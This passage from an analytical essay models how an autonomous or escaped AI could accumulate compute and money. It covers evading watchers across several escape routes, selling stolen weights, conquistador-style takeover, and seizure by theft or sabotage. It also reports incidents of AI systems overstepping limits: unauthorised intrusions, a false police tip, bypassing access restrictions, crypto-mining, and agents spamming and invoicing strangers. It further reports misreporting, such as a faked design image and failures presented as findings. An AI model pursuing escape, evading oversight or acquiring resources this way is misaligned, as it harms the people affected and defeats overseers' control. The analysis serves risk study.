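Yudkowsky's criticism is also weaker for loops than for single events. A candidate has to win a nomination only once, but an actor in a loop faces the same checks every round. An actor with a 95% chance of getting through each step has about a 60% chance of completing a ten-step route once. In the rental loop, the same actor would face 72 steps in two years and have only a 2.5% chance of getting through them all. Differences between actors and learning from experience would improve those odds, but the loop would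 still require all 72 steps.

### When three weak routes beat a strong one

A route works only if all of its steps work, but an actor with several routes needs only one of them to work. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule. An outcome that needs several conditions together is no more likely than the least likely of them, while an outcome that needs only one of them is at least as likely as the most likely.

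Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, uses this distinction to answer critics who treat AI risk as one long chain of unlikely events. An AI system might escape and act on its own, or its owner might release it, perhaps to keep up with competitors or because they trust it. It might also stay under formal human control while people approve whatever it recommends. Blocking one of these paths leaves the others open.

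Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds that a company might put an AI in charge of its business and let it use the company's resources. Such an AI would already have customers, bank accounts and suppliers, so it could run either the rental loop or the building loop without hiding.

Several poor routes can also be better than one good one for an actor that does have to hide. Suppose the strong route has four steps, each with an 85% chance of success. It works 52% of the time. Each of three weaker routes has six steps with an 80% chance, so each works only 26% of the time. If the actor can try all three and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

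1 − (1 − 0.26)³ = 0.60

The fact that each weak route, taken separately, would probably fail does not mean that the actor would probably fail.

### When the routes share a step or a watcher

The actor's chance of success is lower if the three routes share steps. If all three depend on the same payment company, for instance, one refusal blocks them all. With one shared step, the chance that at least one route works falls from 60% to 56%. With two, it falls to 51%, slightly below the strong route's chance on its own. If a shared step had only a 50% chance of success, adding more routes through it could not raise the actor's chance above 50%.

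A watcher who monitors all the routes has a similar effect, even if the routes share no steps. Suppose the actor tries the weak routes one after another, and each failure has a 30% chance of alerting someone who can block the rest. The actor's chance of success falls to 47%, and the strong route becomes the better choice.

A sceptic can lower the estimated chance of success by adding stages, and someone who is worried can raise it by adding routes that are variations on one another. Sotala's list shows several ways for an AI to gain autonomy, but not how likely each is or how much they overlap. To judge whether an actor has many chances or only one, we need to know which steps and watchers its routes share.

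### How long detection has taken

There is no public case of an AI system secretly running a complete loop until someone caught it. The closest evidence comes from cases of AI agents doing things they shouldn't have, people accessing AI models without permission, and people smuggling AI chips.

The most direct example is ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training. Axios reported that ROME's developers responded by restricting it more tightly and improving its training, but did not say how long after the mining began the first alarm came.

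*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, which was older.

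Fortune (2026) reported that none of the victims in the first three cases had detected the intrusions before hearing from Anthropic. In one case, software from Claude ended up on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In another, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a company's application, and it stopped only because it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise.

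Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour whose effects Anthropic considered minimal, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In one incident from the same period, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

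The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in another case at Anthropic, a few human contractors used a flaw to reach AI models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks.

Chip smuggling is closer to large-scale resource acquisition. The US Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty and that the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The company, Hao Global, smuggled about $160 million worth of GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked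 AI tech smuggling network* (2025) dates the guilty pleas to October 2025.

In a later case, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, names the company as EarthMade Computer and dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Lui has not been convicted.

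| Case | First known act | Discovery or legal action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's earliest known intrusion | January 2026 | August 2026, when Anthropic found it | About 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026, when Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| Contractors' access to AI models | Several weeks before the tip | April 2026, when the tip arrived | Several weeks |
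| Hao Global | October 2024 | October 2025, when the company pleaded guilty | About 12 months |
| EarthMade Computer | 2023 | 29 September 2026, when a grand jury indicted Lui | 33 to 45 months |

These intervals are long compared with a round of the rental loop. An actor in that loop would triple its holdings in seven months and multiply them almost sevenfold in twelve, while an actor in the building loop would still be in its first 18-month round. If detection usually took about a year, a secret building loop would fail before it produced a return, but a rental loop might not.

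The dates in the smuggling cases don't show when investigators first noticed anything, and prosecutors may watch a suspect for months before bringing charges. Hao Global's shipments had ended about five months before the guilty plea, and the alleged EarthMade shipments ended at least 21 months before the indictment. The intervals therefore overstate how long detection took, though they do show how long legal consequences can take.

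The Claude cases suggest that not every extra counterparty is an effective watcher. The developer, rather than the organisations that Claude broke into, found the intrusions, because it had kept transcripts of what its models did. An AI system running on machines it had rented for itself would leave its developer no such transcripts, so others would have to find it from the outside. But the agents in these cases committed single acts and had no continuing business with their victims. A supplier or bank that dealt with an actor every month would have more chances to notice something.

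The cases also support the assumption that old records can remain dangerous. Anthropic found the January intrusion in transcripts about seven months old, and the police found the false tip in the website's records once they knew to look. The charges against Lui concern shipments that allegedly began at least 33 months earlier.

### Why caught cases can't give the rate of uncaught ones

Suppose 100 secret operations start on the same day, and each faces a detection rate of 0.10 a month. After two years, investigators have caught 91 of them. Now suppose 1,000 operations start, of which 100 face the same rate and 900 are never caught. Investigators again have 91 cases, with the same range of times from start to detection. They can't tell the two situations apart from their files, even though they have caught 91% of the operations in the first and 9% in the second.

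Average intervals are misleading even when every operation faces the same risk, because they leave out the operations nobody has caught yet, which are the ones that will last longest. If many operations began two years ago with a risk rate of 0.05 a month, investigators would have caught 70% of them by now, after an average of 9.7 months. At a rate of 0.02, they would have caught only 38%, after an average of 11 months. The first rate is two and a half times the second, but the averages differ by little more than a month.

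The public cases are also a skewed sample. Prosecutors are more likely to pursue a $300 million scheme than a small one, and companies report only the incidents they find and choose to disclose. Even without these biases, two smuggling cases and a handful of AI incidents would be too few for a reliable estimate.

Estimating a rate requires examining a defined set of operations, including those nobody suspects. Anthropic came closest after it discovered the fourth intrusion. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four intrusions and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such intrusions were rare in Anthropic's own records, although most of those transcripts never gave Claude a chance to break into anything, and the review could have missed types of misconduct that Claude doesn't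 recognise. Nobody can run a similar search for AI systems operating outside a developer's records.

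## The view that shortcuts make the chain a poor guide

An actor could avoid most of those checks by skipping most of the conversions. It might steal what it wants, sell something valuable it already has, or win over the people who control a resource. If one such move could bring in as much as years of reinvestment, the yields and delays of a loop would be a poor guide to how quickly power accumulates.

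### The rogue employee

Xu and Shulman (2021) made the economic case for this view in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In their opening example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars building an AGI called Alice. Alice copies itself to the internet, where it no longer bears the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI do what its owner wants. Xu and Shulman consider it too simple to conclude that Alice therefore outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times as many resources, so Alice would need an enormous advantage to catch up by ordinary growth.

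They compare Alice to an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund, an investment firm that trades on secret strategies. The employee has $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if unethical methods let the employee's money grow twice as fast as the fund's, the employee would need 13 years to catch up.

But the fund is valuable partly because its strategies beat the market, and the employee knows them. Other funds would pay for that knowledge. Xu and Shulman therefore think the employee may carry closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than 0.01%. Similarly, Alpha's future income depends partly on its chips and customers, but much of it comes from Alice's weights, and Alice has a copy of them.

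### How long catching up takes

The earlier formula for the time until a growing actor uses up the supply of computing power also gives the time until two parties' holdings are equal, if both reinvest everything:

t = ln(gap) / (r₁ − r₂)

Here the gap is the larger party's starting holdings divided by the smaller party's, r₁ is the smaller party's growth rate and r₂ is the larger party's. For a 10,000-fold gap, ln(gap) is 9.21. If the smaller party's yearly growth factor is twice the larger party's, the rates differ by ln 2, or 0.693 a year, and catching up takes 13.3 years.

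A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that the answer is very different if the employee earns 10% a year and the fund earns 5%. Hoagy calculated a wait of 189 years, but the correct figure is about 198, because the employee's money grows relative to the fund's by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, which is a little less than 1.05.

The table also shows the wait for an actor in the rental loop whose rival is in the building loop.

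| Growth of the smaller and larger party | Wait if the smaller starts with 0.01% | Wait if it starts with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor twice as large | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% a year against 5% | 198 years | 49.5 years |
| Rental loop against building loop | 7.8 years | 1.9 years |

Starting with 10% removes three of the four factors of ten in the gap, so it shortens every wait by three quarters. But a party that starts with 10% will still never catch up unless it grows faster than its rival.

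### What the weights might sell for

To estimate what Alice could get for its weights, Xu and Shulman suppose that a second company, Beta, wants to compete with Alpha. They make three assumptions:

- A monopoly on products that use Alice is worth one to three times the trillion dollars that Alice cost to train.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta cuts the available profits by half.
- Beta captures between 10% and 50% of the market.

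They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure is $1 trillion × ½ × 10%, but the most generous assumptions give only $750 billion ($3 trillion × ½ × 50%). The value would reach $1.5 trillion only if competition did not reduce profits at all. Even so, $50 billion is 500 times the rogue employee's cash.

Xu and Shulman support the first assumption with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If someone could soon train an AI capable of taking over the world, an investor could have made a fortune by training a weaker one six months earlier for half the money. Investors who foresaw this would bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until a developer could hope for a threefold return but not a thirtyfold one. If they expected AI to do most of the world's work, they would also invest a large share of the world's wealth in it,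 and Alice's weights would then be worth a lot even relative to the whole economy.

Recent models may have been worth less than they cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (*Can AI companies become profitable?*, 2026) estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before. If Alice were also worth only 40% of its cost, the low end of the range would fall to $20 billion. This comparison probably understates a model's value, because some of the research will also improve later models. But a competitor's model had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues liken leading models to infrastructure that loses value quickly, so an AI that took a year to find a buyer might have little left to sell.

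The second assumption is also doubtful. Another commenter, Ben Pace, argued that two sellers could cut profits by much more than half, because each can undercut the other until the price approaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he had looked briefly for data and found none, but some exist for medicines. Conrad and Lutter (2019), in *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, studied 181 drug products in the United States that had recently lost their monopolies. With one generic producer, the typical generic price was 39% below the brand's earlier price. The gap was 54% with two producers, 79% with four and more than 95% with six or more.

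The effect on profit depends on what the product costs to make. If it costs almost nothing, a 39% price cut reduces the profit on each sale by about 39%, less than Xu and Shulman assume. If it costs 40 cents for every dollar of the original price, the same cut reduces the profit from 60 cents to 21, or by 65%. A 54% cut would leave 6 cents, and a 79% cut would mean a loss on every sale. AI models are expensive to run, so the second case is probably closer to reality, although lower prices would also attract more customers. Beta might also face more competitors, since Alice could sell the same weights to other companies.

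### Whether a buyer would trust the seller

Beta can't fully judge the weights without running them, and once it has a copy, it no longer needs to pay. If it pays first, Alice might deliver nothing, or a copy that works against Beta. Even an honest sale would give Beta an AI that had already escaped from one owner, so Beta would need to spend money on controlling it, just as Alpha did. Xu and Shulman mention distrust and the enforcement of Alpha's legal rights as reasons Beta might win fewer customers, but the same problems could also stop the sale.

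Beta might be more willing if it were in a country where Alpha's rights had little force. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman suggested that governments falling behind in AI might give an escaped system server farms or robots in exchange for technology. He described the system's intellectual property as "maybe worth as much as the planet". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman acknowledged that trust would be a problem, but he thought the AI could start with benefits that a government could check immediately. He thought it could also point out that a rival might take the deal instead.

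A real dispute resembles the hedge fund example. In early 2024, two traders left the trading firm Jane Street for the hedge fund Millennium. Jane Street sued, accusing them of taking a secret strategy for trading Indian options that had earned it $1 billion in 2023 (Claims Journal, 2024). Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by half in March because a competitor was using it. One of the traders replied that the pair had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Both traders denied using any secrets. The two sides settled that December, before any court decided who was right.

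If Jane Street was right, two people left with knowledge worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But they could trade on it only with Millennium's money and within Millennium's limits on daily losses, and they were in court within months. The lawsuit also revealed that the strategy concerned India, a fact Jane Street had wanted to keep secret. An escaped AI that sold its weights would face similar difficulties, and it would have no legal identity and no employer to defend it.

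### Whether resources are the right unit

Donald Hobson, commenting on the post by Xu and Shulman, rejected comparing the two sides' resources at all. In his view, the comparison assumes that each side has a definite amount, can grow only by slowly reinvesting it, and can survive sabotage by a much smaller opponent. He thinks these assumptions are plainly false. A thief can take a company's money, or somebody can influence how the company spends it while the company still owns it on paper. An AI without an army might mislead the commanders of an existing army.

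The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and argued that Alpha and Alice wouldn't compete on equal terms. Alpha has to obey laws that Alice can ignore. And Alpha still runs its own copy of Alice, which might refuse to help or quietly undermine the company's plans. If no amount of money could make that copy work for Alpha, having 10,000 times as much money would be a smaller advantage than it appears.

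People can also hand over resources willingly. Hoagy gave the example of BlackRock, which manages other people's investments and grew mainly because clients entrusted it with more money. Anthropic similarly got most of its money for computing power from investors. Outside investment has the best evidence of all the shortcuts, and it is open mainly to actors that work in public.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best reason to keep counting resources. Suppose an AI with harmful goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If the AI finds a good way to gain influence, any group of people with another 1% could copy it, using AI that shares their goals. If 99 such groups did, the AI would still have 1% of the influence. In the catch-up formula, this makes the two growth rates equal, so the gap never closes. The majority could also stop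 the AI instead of copying it.

Christiano doesn't think this is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, people can't copy a strategy of building smarter AI if they don't know how to make that AI share their goals. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated human values. And an AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can make threats and take risks that people can't match. Hobson's examples fit among these exceptions. Christiano still considers the assumption close enough to true to be a sensible starting point, whereas Hobson and Kokotajlo expect the exceptions to decide the outcome.

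### The conquistador comparison

Kokotajlo's main evidence comes from history. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three commanders who defeated much larger opponents:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. Just over two years later, he had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and took its emperor hostage.
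- Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles, his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large territory quickly with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore not need overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's resources.

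Cortés started with 500 men, but by the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. His side had grown at least 160-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months on average, compared with 4.3 months for the rental loop. Conquest was therefore faster than the business loops in the earlier examples, but it was still compound growth.

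In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest in much the same way. A conqueror starts small and persuades people to obey, and each victory brings in allies who help win the next battle, forming a loop. This loop may also have had a capacity limit. One participant in the discussion after the talk noted that large premodern empires seldom grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the few that did soon broke apart.

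Critics of the comparison argued that European diseases were responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. Afonso's success didn't depend on plague or civil war. Famous conquerors may also be a biased sample. Kokotajlo replies that three from the same small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, though he also thinks that perhaps a dozen other expeditions to the Americas found little and starved.

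The need for allies is a more serious limitation. Many local groups resented Aztec rule and wanted help against it. An AI could recruit people this way only if it found groups that wanted its help and believed its promises. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies' lands, which gives anyone who knows the history a good reason to refuse a similar offer from an AI. But Shulman uses the same history to argue that rival human factions might do much of an AI's work for it, each thinking mainly about its own position.

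### When seizure is itself a chain

Even an actor that simply takes what it wants may have to start small. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The AI begins with no strength and has to use resources to gain it. If it reaches strength y at a cost of c(y), it keeps:

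the holdings of everyone weaker than y − c(y)

If each additional person's holdings are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them, the AI does best by becoming stronger than everyone. But it has to build that strength from what it has already taken, so it must rob the weak before the strong, and it can begin only if robbing the weakest requires no resources.

For example, suppose that ten people, ranked by strength, have $100 each. The AI can rob the weakest for free and must spend $60 on more strength to rob each of the others. After robbing all ten, it has $460 left. Now suppose that the fifth person has better locks, which raise the cost of that robbery from $60 to $240. Robbing all ten would still leave the AI with $280. But after the first four it has only $220, so it can't afford the fifth and never reaches the rest.

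Gans avoids this problem by assuming that the cost of strength rises smoothly. Where it doesn't, one well-defended target can protect everyone above it, unless the AI can borrow the missing $20 or bypass that target.

Gans also gives a reason why an AI might not try to seize resources. He assumes that an AI can improve a skill only by switching on another AI that specialises in it. If the paperclip maker switched on an AI that specialised in gaining power, that AI would become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources. The paperclip maker would foresee this and leave that AI off. It would still switch on research AIs, since they couldn't take anything from it. Without the strength to seize resources, it would have to get them through voluntary trade, so it would again depend on loops like those in the earlier sections.

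As Gans acknowledges, this result fails if a single AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. It also depends on the two AIs having different goals, so an AI that could make a stronger copy with the same goals would face less risk from it. The model also leaves out coalitions, although Cortés won by building one.

### A shortcut as one more conversion

Most of these shortcuts can be represented in the network of conversions as arrows with a high yield, a short delay and a high risk. Going from 0.01% to 10% of a rival's holdings multiplies an actor's resources by 1,000, the same increase as 43 months in the rental loop would produce. If the actor can do this only once, its long-run growth rate stays the same, but it may overtake its rival years earlier.

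Such a shortcut can still be attractive despite a high risk of failure, because slow growth is risky too. Suppose an actor hides in the rental loop, with a 2% risk of being caught at each step, while its rival openly runs the building loop. If the actor starts with 0.01% of its rival's holdings, it needs 94 rounds to catch up and has a 0.3% chance of avoiding detection that long. If it starts with 10%, it needs 24 rounds and has a 23% chance. A shortcut from 0.01% to 10% therefore improves the actor's chance of catching up if it works more than about once in 70 attempts, even if failure means losing everything. If the theft left evidence that doubled the risk at every later step, the shortcut would have to work more than about once in 16 attempts.

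Sabotage is harder to include, because an actor that destroys half of its rival's holdings hasn't converted anything. The catch-up formula can still give sabotage a value, since halving the gap saves ln 2 / (r₁ − r₂), or about seven months for an actor in the rental loop whose rival is in the building loop.

Hobson's objection is strongest when one party quietly controls what another owns. If a company's managers follow an AI's advice without question, the company still holds the money, the chips and the legal authority, and makes the same conversions with the same delays. Someone who knew every yield in the network could correctly predict how fast the company would grow but mistake the AI's growing power for the company's.

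## Evidence on whether AI work pays for its computing power

An AI system that has no investors and can't steal what it needs has to earn it. The fastest way is the rental loop, in which the system sells work and uses the income to rent more computing power. If the loop returns less than it consumes, the system has no fast route to more resources and will run out of money long before a chip shortage affects it. The first measurable point on which the four views differ is therefore whether the rental loop's gain exceeds 1 without human help.

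### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to fund itself as:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. An agent that only just meets the condition can keep operating but can't grow.

Failed attempts can easily be the largest cost. An agent that succeeds with probability p at jobs paying P breaks even if each attempt costs p × P. If a job pays $200 and an attempt costs $20, the agent needs to succeed 10% of the time to break even. At that rate, it spends $200 per success on average, $180 of it on failed attempts.

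Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test measures an agent's revenue and costs together. The best available evidence consists of separate data on the two conversions and a few small trials of the whole loop.

### How much work the chips can do

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The researchers first estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, based on OpenAI's chips and, separately, on the number of ChatGPT messages.

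Converting GPT-5's output into a number of workers requires an estimate of how many tokens match a person's working day. One method uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The other uses software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on these, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods.

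The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, where the potential profit was large. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer. An agent that could charge the engineer's price would convert computing power to money at a yield of 5 to 100.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will produce through 2027. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limits production. Li and Bye therefore converted projected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140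 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than calculating speed, the usual measure of computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* also takes account of memory and the connections between chips. It finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for calculating speed alone.

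These estimates count hours of work, including hours that produce nothing a client would accept. Li and Bye also doubt that there will be enough demand. If only a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, developers would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If their recent growth continued, their annual revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell all of that work for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices by 62% to 81%.

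### The falling price of AI performance

The same amount of computing power also produces better work each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

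The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests that included software engineering. They also note that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. An agent that needs the best model to satisfy its clients may therefore face rising costs even as the price of any given level of performance falls.

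Most paid work is harder to check than answers to test questions. A commenter called Mira argued that the cost of finishing open-ended work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected this total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may come from a subsidy rather than better technology. An agent renting computing power would benefit from the subsidy only while it lasted.

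Competition will probably also lower the price of the work, so a yield of 5 or more is unlikely to last for any job that AI can do reliably.

### Selling freelance work

The best evidence on the second conversion, from work to money, comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, such as animation, architecture, web design and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed these projects for clients and earned a combined $143,991. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

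At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%, or 38 projects. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The July tests predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models could probably do better.

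Some of the improvement came from giving agents more time, more software and feedback on their work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it.

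### What an attempt earns

The median project in the index paid $200, but a few large ones raised the average to $600. An agent's expected income therefore depends on which projects it gets right. Manus earned $1,720 from the six projects it completed acceptably, an average of $287 each, which is less than half the average for the index. Over all 240 attempts, it earned about $7 per attempt.

The table shows the expected income per attempt for the newer models if their successful projects paid the median price, Manus's average, or the overall average. The last column shows the most the testers let each model spend on a project.

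| Model | Success rate | Income at $200 | Income at $287 | Income at $600 | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $18 | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $24 | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $45 | $95 | $150 |

An attempt with Fable 5 would break even at a cost of $32 to $95, depending on the price. An attempt that reached the $150 spending limit would lose money at all three prices. The testers chose limits that most attempts would not reach, so the typical attempt cost less. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, but its limit was three times as high, so it may have earned less per dollar of computing power.

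The $600 column may be more accurate for these models than it was for Manus. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer, and Brand and Burnham note that longer projects generally paid more.

Falling prices could soon close the remaining gap. If the cost of Fable 5's level of performance started at $150 and fell by 47% a quarter, it would reach $95 after about two months and $32 after about seven. Some models are already very cheap to run. MiniMax M2.5, which Qu and colleagues mention, reportedly costs about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that price, a 24-hour attempt would break even if the agent succeeded 4% of the time on $600 projects or 12% of the time on $200 ones, though a cheaper model may well fail more often.

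An agent could also raise its income by choosing its jobs. Scale AI found that the first agents succeeded mainly at making images and sound, and at some writing and data work. If Fable 5 could skip half of the projects and lose only a tenth of its successes, its success rate would rise from 15.8% to 28.5%. At $287 a project, its expected income per attempt would rise from $45 to $82.

But agents are poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected project files as a client would. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.3%, so at least 65% of its approvals were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

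The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding clients. About five in six of Fable 5's clients would receive work below a professional's standard, which would hurt the agent's reputation. The freelancers who did the original projects had each worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, the website where they found their clients. A new seller with a poor record might not get the same jobs or prices.

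### Work that is almost good enough

Agents do better at some other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index favours projects that judges can look at or listen to, and models are weaker at those than at writing and research. Brand and Burnham compare the index with GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals about seven hours on average. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, while the best score on the index was 4%. In both tests, the model gets everything it needs in the initial instructions and files, and no client answers questions or asks for changes.

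Epoch AI tested models on something closer to an ordinary job, giving them tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still considered this a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

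Partial success can be worth little to a client. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A client would have had to catch the error and redo part of the work, or would have paid for a false conclusion.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard for employees. But the staff had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that task. The value of AI work to a client can therefore rise suddenly when a model meets the client's standard, after years in which better scores made no difference to what an unaided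 agent could sell.

### Agents running businesses with real money

A business has to find customers as well as satisfy them. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours managing an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It had a computer, an email address, $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and a loss of $447. The agent spent $99.50 of this on 50 app testers, whom it encouraged to pay for the app to make its results look better. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

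The agent found several ways to improve the app but reasonably decided that finding users was more urgent. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. Its card payments failed because of a fault at the bank and an expired login. It had the most success when it asked the founder of a patients' support group for help. He let it advertise on the group's forum, and when a check for automated visitors blocked the agent, he agreed to post the message himself.

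Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models 72 hours, $300 each and the tools to start businesses of their own. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, and the agents spent another $360. With no outside revenue, the loop gain was zero and would have been zero at any AI price. If prices had been 13 times lower, the model fees would have been about $215, and the agents would still have lost money.

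Several agents tried to make up for the lack of customers with spam. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code and emailed them free reports. When its email provider stopped it from sending more, it sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them so many offers that one started a thread to complain. Almost every agent also chose to spend most of its time inactive, and one did nothing for more than 40 hours in a row.

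The trials are weak evidence about whether the agents had anything worth buying. The agents' 2,797 emails and few advertisements brought only 11 genuine visitors. Even a shop that sold something to 3% of its visitors would have a 72% chance of selling nothing to 11 visitors. Three days is also a short time to start a business, and many people would have had no sales by then either.

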